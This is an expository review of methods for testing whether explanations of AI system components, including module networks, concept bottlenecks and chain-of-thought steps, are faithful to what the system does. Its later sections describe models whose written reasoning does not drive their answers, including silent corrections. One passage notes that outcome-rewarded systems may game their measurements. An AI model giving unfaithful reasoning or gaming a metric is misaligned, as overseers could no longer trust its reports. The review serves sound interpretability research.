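# Faithful explanations for the components of decomposed AI systems

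## What a decomposed AI system is and what a faithful explanation must get right

A decomposed AI system is one whose work people can divide among parts and explain part by part. The parts may be programs that engineers built separately, lines of reasoning that a model wrote while working out an answer, or pieces that researchers found inside a network after training. Any part that has its own explanation is a component. The explanation is usually a short claim about what the component does, such as "finds the dogs in a picture" or "keeps only the black dogs". Such claims are easy to write and believe, but they may not be true of the system, so anyone who relies on them needs a way to check them.

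### How a system comes to have parts

Engineers can design an AI system as separate parts. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the non-profit research laboratory Ought, gives the example of a question-answering system in which one network turns a question into web searches, another picks relevant extracts from the results, and another condenses a long answer into a short one. Engineers train each network separately, using demonstrations or feedback specific to its task. Neural module networks, also designed in parts, answer questions about pictures by chaining small networks with names such as "find" and "count".

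A language model can instead write out its work in steps before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses a fact-checking case that links the Rodney King riots to the most populous county in the United States. A model might write that the riots happened in Los Angeles County, then that no other American county has more people, and then that the claim holds, with each line being a component.

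Other systems are built whole, and researchers decompose them afterwards. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few recognisable features. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general idea with a model that classifies animals and their colours. The mechanisms for animal and colour look tangled in the original network, but appear separate after the network is restructured without changing its behaviour.

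A neural network takes an input as a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, applies a simple fixed function to the results, and repeats this through many layers until it produces an output. Training sets the weights by adjusting them slightly, over many examples, in whichever direction makes the output less wrong. A component's activation is the number, or list of numbers, it produces on a given input. An intervention is a deliberate change to a component to see what changes downstream. For instance, a researcher might set one activation to zero while the network processes a picture and check whether the answer changes.

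Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read every number in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. They compare these researchers to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body. That biologist might still be unable to explain how the body works, and researchers are in the same position because networks come from training and not from an engineer's plan. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Researchers know a neural network's machinery completely, but an explanation of a component is a claim about the algorithm.

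A component's name is only a hypothesis about what it does, so components that engineers named in advance need the same scrutiny as those that researchers discovered. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a "representation" network that turns observations into states, a "dynamics" network that takes a state and a move and returns the next state, and a "prediction" network that estimates how good a state is and which moves to make. Training adjusts all three together, for reward and for consistency with one another. Ought observes that the dynamics network therefore need not contain any dynamics that a person would recognise.

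### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a program can learn to write fluent reasons for a model's decisions by imitating reasons that people wrote, but that training doesn't require the reasons to match how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasoning.

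Nobody can certify that an explanation is faithful by reading it and finding it sensible. People who need the explanation do not already understand the model, so they have nothing to compare the explanation with. Comparing it with the correct answer to the task does not help either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should describe the error.

Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what a model relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg give the same warning about models that designers present as interpretable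 by construction. Researchers treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each part of its input, as a built-in explanation until later tests cast doubt on this.

Sun still uses the distinction in 2026 and adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps someone reach a concrete goal. The main difficulty, according to Sun, is that no one can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. When Sun trained models to score better on one measure of faithfulness for written reasoning, their scores on other measures did not consistently improve. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless the reader knows which test the explanation passed.

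### A right answer from the wrong steps

Suppose someone shows a system a picture of three dogs, two black and one brown, and asks how many dogs are black. The system translates the question into a small program, count(filter[black](find[dogs])), and runs it from the inside out. The explanation is that "find" picks out every dog, "filter" discards the ones that are not black, and "count" counts the rest. Now suppose that "find" actually returns only the two black dogs.

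| Step | Output according to the explanation | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| find[dogs] | three dogs | two black dogs |
| filter[black] | two black dogs, after discarding the brown one | the same two dogs, with nothing discarded |
| count | 2 | 2 |

The answer is right, so a person who reads only the program and the answer sees nothing wrong. Yet the explanation of "find" is false, and so is the explanation of what "filter" did, because no brown dog ever reached it. This run cannot show whether "filter" would have discarded a brown dog or passes on whatever it receives. An intervention that gives "filter" all three dogs would show which.

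The system answers this question correctly but fails on related ones. When asked how many dogs there are, the program count(find[dogs]) returns two, and when asked how many are brown, the system returns zero. The problem is worse if "find" has access to the wording of the question. It could then return only black dogs when the word "black" appears, only brown ones when "brown" appears, and every dog when the question mentions no colour. Every answer would be correct, so no amount of testing answers would expose the false explanation.

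Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful when its steps match the model's internal steps. At each layer i, an explanation E predicts an activation sᵢ and the model M produces an activation xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful to M over a distribution of inputs D to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at each layer on inputs from D. If each step of the dog program counts as a layer, sᵢ and xᵢ match at the last step but not at the first.

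This is a stricter standard than much earlier work used. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness relied on the often unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The "find" component that reads the question is a counterexample to that assumption.

Layers may be the wrong units to compare. Gauderis and colleagues note that an engineer can often rewrite a multi-layer computation to use fewer or more layers, and that some mechanisms span layers. They would compare component by component instead. Their definition requires each explanation to include enough detail for someone to reconstruct what the component computes, to within a tolerance ε. This rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component in a network but doesn't give enough detail to reconstruct any of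 them.

### Faithful to what degree, and on which inputs

An explanation that a person can follow is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out and will not match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that explanations should be graded by how faithful they are, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input, rather than judged either faithful or unfaithful. A critic who looks for a counterexample will nearly always find one, and users learn little from it about whether the explanation is good enough for their purpose.

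The dog counter shows why the inputs matter. In a picture where every dog is black, the faulty "find" returns every dog, so the explanation "find returns every dog" is true. That explanation would score perfectly on a test set of such pictures but fail on every picture that contains a dog of another colour, so its score on a mixed set depends mostly on how the tester chose the pictures. It is too vague to grade. Someone could check, and a later tester could overturn, a more specific claim such as "On street photographs with up to five dogs, find returns every dog in at least 95 pictures out of 100."

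Gauderis and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of input. If an explanation agrees with the model on naturally occurring data, it fits what the model ordinarily does. Agreement on data from interventions also shows that the explanation still holds when someone changes a component, which matters to an engineer who plans to alter or repair the system. Their faithfulness term is the amount of information needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model, and they would choose the simplest explanation that keeps this amount within a limit the user sets. A safety auditor and a student could reasonably set different limits for the same network.

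### Why people want systems built from explainable parts

Ought wanted to build AI systems that people could trust the way engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope. The engineers had no record of near-identical telescopes, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for its deployment. Ought's example was a literature review. A person deciding whether to take iron supplements might define the question, search for studies, check each for a relevant population, a randomised design and a low risk of bias, discard those that fail, and summarise the rest. Each step is short enough for a person to demonstrate and judge. Supervising process means training a system on the quality of such steps, rather than on its final result, which is called supervising outcomes.

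Ought gave two reasons to prefer process. Some tasks that matter, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, yield no outcomes in time to train on. And a capable system rewarded for a measured outcome may learn to raise the measurement without doing the job. A sceptic can reply that human supervision is scarce and might be better used to specify outcomes well than to perfect a complex procedure. Ought itself conceded that a harder problem arises when a system with meaningful components is tuned as a whole against one overall score. The score usually rises while the components drift from their stated jobs. Computer vision and language processing both began with more structured systems, and end-to-end training displaced them. The dog counter could fail similarly, because training that rewards only correct final counts doesn't penalise a "find" component that has taken over the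 work of "filter".

Conjecture, an AI safety company, took a similar approach in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), with more emphasis on containment. It proposed systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out a given piece of reasoning, provided that the description of the piece held and did not "leak", meaning that there was no unaccounted-for behaviour in the background. Conjecture modelled this on the programming language Rust, which rules out unsafe uses of memory by default and makes programmers mark any exception with the word "unsafe", so readers can find every place where the guarantee doesn't apply. Conjecture wanted a similar record of where a system used "Magic", its term for computation that works without anyone knowing how. It accepted that some Magic would remain and that its route to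 advanced AI would be slower.

Neither programme changed how developers build the most capable models, which are still trained end to end. Ought put its ideas into Elicit, a research assistant for working with scientific papers, which became a separate company in 2023. Conjecture withheld most technical details of its proposal on the grounds that other developers were racing towards more powerful systems. In March 2026 its co-founder and chief executive, Connor Leahy, announced that the company was closing. Components still need to do what their descriptions state, as both programmes required, but people now mostly have to test for this after the system is built.

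### Four questions for any component

A check on a component's explanation answers at least one of these questions.

1. Is the component active when the explanation implies that it should be? "Find" should respond to the brown dog as well as the black ones, and should stay silent on a picture of cats.
2. Does it have the stated effect? If a researcher removes one black dog from the output of "find", the final count should drop to one. A component can respond to exactly the right inputs and still contribute nothing to the answer.
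3. Does anything bypass it? If the researcher blanks out everything that "find" returns and the system still answers two, the count came by another path. A related fault is leakage: information reaches later components without appearing in the output that the explanation describes, as when the shape of a box around a dog also encodes the dog's colour.
4. Do the components add up to the whole? Someone can replace each component with its description, run the descriptions in order on new pictures, and compare the results with the system's own. Gauderis and colleagues warn that if the division into parts was a poor one, every description can be correct and the set can still fail to explain what the system does.

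## Checking modules that were designed for a named job

When engineers design a component, they decide its explanation in advance. For example, a module called "find" should find things. A tester can compare the module's output on a given input with the output it should produce. Ordinary networks seldom develop parts with such clear roles on their own. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) trained standard networks to add two separate pairs of numbers and found that they learned addition twice, in different weights, instead of reusing one adder.

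### How a neural module network works

In a neural module network, a parser turns a sentence into a program, and an executor runs the program by passing data through a small trained network, called a module, for most steps. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))), which checks whether the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs.

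In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues studied one such network for pictures and one for text. In the picture network, an object detector first proposes 36 boxes per image that might contain objects. To count black dogs, the "find" module gives each box a probability of containing a dog, "filter" should lower the probability of every box whose dog is not black, and "count" turns the probabilities into a number. In the text network, "find" spreads probability over the words of a passage, and other modules pick out numbers and dates, compare them or add them up.

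Training usually supplies only the sentence, the picture and the correct final answer, so it does not penalize a "find" like the one in the three-dog example. The problem is worse when "count" is flexible. If "count" has access to the visual details of each box, it can learn to find, filter and count by itself, and training then does little to make the earlier modules' outputs meaningful. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes and "count" still returned the correct number, three.

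### Scoring a module against a person's answer

Earlier researchers had mostly inspected a few examples by eye or asked people to rate how clear the module outputs were. Subramanian and colleagues measured module-wise faithfulness, the degree to which each module's output matches what its named job requires. They compared the outputs with gold outputs, which are those a person would expect from each module. For 536 examples from NLVR2, a dataset in which a sentence truly or falsely describes a pair of photographs, experts drew the boxes that each module should return. For 215 questions from DROP, a dataset of questions about passages of text, annotators marked the correct stretches of text. They scored the modules on correct programs throughout, so that a parser's mistake would not count against a module.

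For pictures, a proposed box matches a drawn box if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match some drawn box, and recall is the share of drawn boxes that some selected box matches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Suppose a picture has three dogs and "find" selects four boxes, of which two match the first dog, one matches the second and one is on a bench. Precision is 3/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is about 0.71. Subramanian and colleagues computed these scores for each example and averaged them.

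On text, the score is an error, so lower is better. For each marked span, the scorer adds up the module's probabilities for the words in it and takes the negative logarithm, then sums the results over all spans. With natural logarithms, a module that places half its probability on the only correct span scores 0.69, and one that places 1% there scores 4.6. A module whose probabilities sum to one cannot score zero when a question has several correct spans, because it has to divide the probability among them. With three separate spans, the best possible score is about 3.3. The text scores are therefore more useful for comparing networks on the same questions than for judging how close any one of them is to perfect.

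### What made the modules more faithful

The picture results show how little the accuracy of the final answer reveals about the modules.

| Picture network | Answer accuracy | F1, all modules | F1, "find" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Summing counter | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph counter, context removed | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
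| Graph counter, supervised outputs | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Graph counter, both fixes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Highest possible score | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The highest possible score is below 1 because modules can only choose among the boxes the detector proposes, and some objects have no suitable box. The most accurate module network nearly matched the 71.7% accuracy of a comparable network without modules, but its modules barely did the jobs they were named for.

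Making "count" less capable had the largest single effect. The flexible counter receives the visual features of the boxes, so it can do the other modules' work. The summing counter only adds up the probabilities it receives and has nothing to learn, so the answer can improve only if the earlier modules output better probabilities. But it counts a dog twice when two boxes cover it, and twenty boxes that each have a 5% probability of containing a dog add up to one dog even when there is none. The graph counter uses fewer than 300 adjustable numbers to learn to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes, and it doesn't receive the visual features either.

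Supervising outputs means training a module directly on the result it should return. Subramanian and colleagues first trained "find" and "filter" on questions from another dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?", for which the correct boxes were available. This raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy.

Removing context addresses a less obvious problem. Modern language networks represent each word partly through its neighbours, so in the phrase "red car" the numbers for "car" also contain some information about "red". The module find[car] can then return only the red cars, leaving nothing for "filter" to remove. Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the words that a module was not supposed to use before they computed its input. Without this fix, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in one picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of the llamas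 was eating. With the fix, it selected the right boxes. Removing context lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when used alone, but by only 0.9 points when combined with supervised outputs.

Supervision also helped on text, where it cut the error score from 11.2 to 6.5 while the score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Supervision covered only the modules that find numbers and dates, but the error for the ordinary "find" module also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6.

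The text network could also include a catch-all module, "extract-answer", which predicts an answer directly from the passage. It is useful when no program fits the question, but whenever the parser chooses it, the more interpretable modules get no training. In networks trained without correct programs, removing this module improved the error score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

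A missing module can do similar harm. If the network has no module for picking the largest value, a question about the longest touchdown reduces to find[touchdown], and "find" must also pick the longest one. Subramanian and colleagues removed the sorting and comparison modules and reported that faithfulness worsened to 8.4 (lower is better). The supervised network scored 6.5 and the network without supervision scored 11.2, so this result supports their argument only if the supervised network is the fair comparison.

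More faithful modules did not reliably generalise better. Subramanian and colleagues tested three picture networks on longer programs than any in training, on programs with more filters, and on combinations of modules that had not appeared together in training. The least faithful network tended to do best. In the text test, the network was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on questions about minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. The supervision made the modules more faithful but also gave the network additional information, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

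### What the faithfulness score leaves out

The score measures whether a module's output is correct by human standards, so a module can score low even if it is attempting its named job. The best picture network averaged 0.71 when it had to find dogs, which are common in the dataset, but 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. A module that looks for safety pins but misses them gets the same score as one that does something else entirely. Neither module is reliable, but the explanation "this module looks for safety pins" is false only for the second. Object size also affects the score. The "relocate" module deals with small things such as tongues and spots, which are hard to draw boxes around, and its highest possible score is only 0.75.

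Nor does a good score show that later modules use the output, since a flexible "count" can ignore it.

The scoring rule also affects the scores. The best network's 0.47 becomes 0.38 if the scorer pools all boxes across the dataset, and 0.55 if each use of a module counts separately. It rises to 0.62 under a lenient rule that doesn't penalise selected boxes that overlap the right object only a little. The same network scores highest under every rule, so the main finding holds, but smaller differences depend on the rule. The summing and graph counters tie at 0.28 under the original rule, the summing counter leads by 0.48 to 0.43 when each use counts separately, and the graph counter leads by 0.38 to 0.34 under the lenient rule. Anyone who reports such a score should also state the rule and the highest possible score.

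### Models that route everything through named concepts

Unlike a module network, which runs a different program for each question, a concept bottleneck model always works in the same two stages. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a function g maps an input x to named concepts c, and a function f maps those concepts to a label y, so the prediction is f(g(x)). For knee x-rays, g estimated ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f used them to predict a grade for arthritis. For photographs of birds, g estimated 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and f used them to choose among 200 species.

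Koh and colleagues compared several ways to train the two stages. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's estimates. Joint training adjusts both together to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a chosen weight. The joint model's typical error on the x-rays was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, it chose the wrong species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24.0% for the independent model. The joint model got individual bird concepts wrong about 3% of the time.

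The design also lets a user correct the model. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that concept and see how the grade changes. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, replacing two concepts with their true values cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model that gave the concepts little weight, correcting them slightly increased the error, which should not happen if a model uses its concepts as named.

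### How information leaks through a concept score

Most of these models pass soft concepts to the label stage, meaning scores such as 0.98 and not a plain yes or no. The decimals can carry information that the concept's name does not mention. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concepts cannot separate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joint training produces these scores:

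| Animal | "Fur" score | "Tail" score | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.98 | 0.95 | yes, yes |
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.98 | yes, yes |

Every concept score rounds to the correct value, and a label stage that learns "cat if the fur score is higher than the tail score" always predicts the correct label. The stated explanation, that the model decided from fur and tail, is false because the model used the difference between their scores. If a user corrects both scores to 1, that difference disappears and the model can only guess.

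In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for this by training x-ray models with only one concept each. One concept should support only a rough grade, and models given its true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Most of the information they used must therefore have passed through the concept's score without being about the concept. Independently and sequentially trained models had errors much closer to those of models given the true value, and Margeloiu and colleagues recommended independent training.

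Training the stages separately does not fully solve the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a concept stage to recognise handwritten fours and fives, then froze it and trained a label stage to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. They had removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a label stage using only those true values should have been right 50% of the time. The model was right 69% of the time. Each score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between, for example, "four" and "not four", and that distance varies by digit. The scores therefore carried information about odd and even that the label stage could use, even though the concept stage was not trained to provide it.

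Leakage is greater when a needed concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least two concepts were "yes", and then gave the model only two of them. Those two determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. When they differ, the label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so a model using only their true values cannot exceed 75% accuracy. The joint model exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores also partly predicted the missing third concept, even though the concepts were independent in the data.

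Havasi and colleagues found that one jointly trained bird model named the right species for 82.1% of images but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of them. Even a model that got each concept right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 112 right for only about a third of images. But another joint model, which gave the concepts more weight, reached 47.9%, so the difficulty of getting every concept right doesn't explain the 0.1%. Sequential and joint models still chose wrong labels after Havasi and colleagues had corrected every concept.

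Koh and colleagues had suggested another reason why corrections can fail. A label stage trained on scores such as 0.7 may handle an exact 0 or 1 badly because such values were rare in its training data. Failure after a correction is therefore only a warning sign of leakage. Comparing the model's accuracy with the accuracy that the true concepts allow, as Margeloiu and Mahinpei did, gives clearer evidence.

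### Measuring leakage

Researchers have since tried to put a number on leakage. One widely used score, concept-to-label leakage, compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the label with how much the true concept does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score for concept i, cᵢ is its true value and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before we know any concept, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "fur" is always "yes", so knowing it reduces the uncertainty by 0 bits. The predicted score is 0.98 for one animal and 0.95 for the other, so knowing it removes the full 1 bit. The leakage is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum.

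These quantities are hard to compute for continuous scores, so researchers estimate them. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, trained classifiers to estimate a related measure on synthetic data, and found that the measure's stability depended on the choice of classifier. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) avoids this problem with a simpler comparison. It trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and counts any advantage the second has as leakage. Its example is a model that improves its guess of "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the score for "young".

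A low leakage score does not show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for the leakiest of the four designs it compared, and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, each from a single training run. ECBM has the lowest score because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so the information it uses does not pass through them.

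*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs on three image datasets. Hard models, which pass only yes-or-no values to the label stage, leaked almost nothing. On the bird dataset, they still reached 72% to 73% accuracy, the same range as an ordinary network. On PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts for 158 classes, hard models reached 9% or 10% and soft models 71% to 75%.

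A predictor given the true PartImageNet concepts reaches only about 12% label accuracy. The soft models' extra 60 or so points must have come from something other than the yes-or-no facts the concepts name. Those models still predicted 98% or 99% of the concepts correctly, so they would have looked excellent to anyone who checked only concept accuracy and label accuracy.

A concept stage can also have high concept accuracy without detecting the concept itself. In the standard bird dataset, researchers give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a model can score well by recognising the species and outputting that species' attributes. Alshami and colleagues tested models on synthetic bird images with one attribute swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance. Maps of which pixels affect a concept support the same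 conclusion but are less reliable. Between 22% and 68% of the evidence for bird concepts fell on the right body part, depending on the model and the mapping method.

### Whether a model should leak at all

Hard concepts are the most direct remedy for leakage, and Havasi and colleagues tried to reduce the accuracy lost by using them. They had the model predict concepts one after another, so that a "yes" for fur could rule out scales. With this change, a hard model got every bird concept right on 81.4% of images and the species right on 81.7%, making it about as accurate as the leaky models.

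Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values to carry information missing from an incomplete set of concepts. The user can average out this channel when an explanation must use only named concepts. They also defined a completeness score, I(y; c)/I(y; c, x), the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might duplicate a concept and make corrections to it less effective. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, corrections still worked, although they worked less well on the bird data when the model had only one or two groups of concepts.

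*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats hard concepts as an ad hoc patch. It argues that concept bottleneck models lack a true information bottleneck, a training objective that keeps what a representation needs for its concept and removes the rest. In the comparison by Alshami and colleagues, the model built on this idea had the highest accuracy at classifying birds, 74%, but its concept accuracy was 72%, while every other model reached at least 95%. It also leaked more information than the hard models.

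Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should not try to eliminate leakage, because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales can either leak or be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training models to keep their label error low when a user has corrected every concept. In the cat and dog example, such a model would still name the right animal after someone set both scores to 1.

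That is a sensible goal for someone who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but it does not make the explanation true, because the model would still be using something other than fur and tail. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete set of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This reply is weaker for strictly hard models with no side channel, because their label stage receives only yes-or-no values, and those values account for the prediction even when it is wrong. A developer who accepts benign leakage should describe the concepts as part of the basis for the label and report how accurate the labels would be if predicted from the true concepts alone.

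### The order of checks for a designed module

The tester should first compare each module's outputs with gold outputs, because this takes little effort and the later checks reuse the results. The sample should include rare cases and cases that break the usual link between the module's job and the final answer, such as a bird with an attribute its species normally lacks. The tester should score each module separately, since an average across modules can hide one that does nothing.

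The tester then corrects the inputs, for instance by giving "filter" the gold output of "find", and scores the module again. The final answers should also improve. If they get worse, the tester can retrain the later module on gold values. Good results after retraining suggest that the answers got worse only because the module had not been trained on exact values. If the retrained system is still less accurate than the original was with uncorrected inputs, the original was probably using information that the gold values do not contain.

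To find bypasses, the tester first lists every route by which the input can reach a later module, such as visual features passed to a counter, neighbouring words, a side channel, or the decimals of a score. The tester then closes one route at a time and measures how accuracy changes. For instance, rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 removes any information carried by the decimals. Finally, blanking out the module's output shows whether the system needs the module.

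The last check compares the system's accuracy with that of an unrestricted network trained on the same data. By this comparison, the best set of fixes for the picture modules lost 3 points, and hard concepts lost 67 or 68 on PartImageNet. When the loss is that large and the modules match their gold outputs, the list of concepts is probably too short, and adding concepts is a better repair than letting the scores carry information the list leaves out.

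## Checking whether an answer depends on the written steps before it

When a language model writes out its work, each step is both a component and an explanation of that component. For example, "2 × 9 = 18" is a step and also a claim about what the model did. But the model may not have used that step to reach its answer. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token can draw on all the earlier text, including the original question, so the answer can come from the written steps or directly from the question. Similarly, the flexible "count" module used the picture directly instead of the output it received from "find".

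### Stepwise and skip-step reasoning

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, gave these two routes exact definitions and trained small networks that could take either. Each training example was a chain with a question e₁, a written step e₂ and a solution e₃, such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, as a clock wraps around at 12, so −1 becomes 96. The correct result of the whole question is f(e₁), and the correct result of the written step is f₂(e₂). A model reasons stepwise if its solution is always f₂(e₂), whatever the question was, and skip-step if its solution is always f(e₁), whatever the step was.

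Both rules give 96 on the chain above, so nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart by reading it. Suppose a tester changes the 18 to 30 and lets the model finish.

| Kind of model | Solution after 18 − 19 | Solution after 30 − 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 96 | 11 |
| Skip-step | 96 | 96 |
| Mixed | 96 | any of the 97 numbers, about equally likely |

Wang and colleagues found the mixed behaviour in networks that were partway between the other two. These networks compare the question with the step and, when the two disagree, spread their probability over every possible solution. Their answers nearly always change when the step changes, but they aren't computing the answer from the step. A tester should therefore check that the answer changed to the value the altered step implies (11 here), not just that it changed.

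One of the study's measures is the non-flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's top answer stays the same after a random number replaces the one in the step. A perfect skip-step model scores 100%. A perfect stepwise model scores about 1%, because the random number has a 1 in 97 chance of matching the original.

Whether a network learned stepwise or skip-step reasoning depended on how reliable the steps were in training. Wang and colleagues used random numbers to corrupt chosen shares of the questions and steps. On clean data, a network could have scored perfectly with either kind of reasoning, and it learned the stepwise kind. Corrupting more of the steps made little difference up to a threshold, after which altering a step hardly affected the solution. With 1% of questions and 10% of steps corrupted, a network started with stepwise reasoning, went through the mixed phase and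 ended with skip-step reasoning. It kept reasoning stepwise when 10% of questions and 1% of steps were corrupted.

Wang and colleagues attribute the networks' early reliance on the written steps to simplicity, since finishing from the step takes one operation and starting from the question takes two. When they lengthened the question to (a + b) × c − d, it took more corrupted steps to make the networks switch to working from the question. These were three-layer networks trained only to predict the next token, so the thresholds will not carry over to commercial models. But the same training method and data format produced both kinds of reasoning, and the finished chains looked alike.

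### Altering and removing steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind on a full-sized language model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with dots. Answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks larger models' answers depended on it less. Rewording made little difference, which is evidence against the wording carrying hidden information, a form of leakage.

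Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, built a larger test from 7,186 problems in seven areas, including maths, code, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, another model wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Han and colleagues placed this at the start of the tested model's own reasoning, as if the tested model had written it, and let it continue. They counted a problem only if the planted reasoning conflicted with the conclusion the model reached on its own.

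To pass on a problem, a model must give output that is coherent from reasoning to answer, with any change of conclusion explained, both with and without the planted reasoning. The planted reasoning must also change either the conclusion of the model's further reasoning or its answer. For example, a problem might ask how far a candle burns down from one o'clock to five at 2 centimetres an hour. The model's own answer is 8 centimetres, and the planted reasoning gives 10 because of a miscounted hour.

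| What the model does next | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasons on to 10 and answers 10 | Faithful |
| Reasons on to 10 and answers 8 without comment | Unfaithful |
| Points out the miscounted hours and answers 8 | Unfaithful |

The first row is right about faithfulness, although the answer is wrong. The second is what Han and colleagues call a silent correction. The third follows from the scoring formula but is harder to defend. The model's output explained what was wrong with the planted step and returned to the original conclusion, but the formula records no influence because the conclusion was the same as in the first run.

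Across twelve open models, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. Most failures came from incoherence after the planted reasoning rather than a lack of influence, so the questionable rule probably accounts for the smaller part of them. Models passed the test on 24% of code problems and 28% of maths problems, compared with 70% of legal ones. Han and colleagues think that in code and maths a model has to repair any error before it can finish, and models often do so without mentioning it. The areas are not strictly comparable. In paper review, the planted reasoning disagreed with the model's own view less than half the time, so that score comes from a more selected set of problems.

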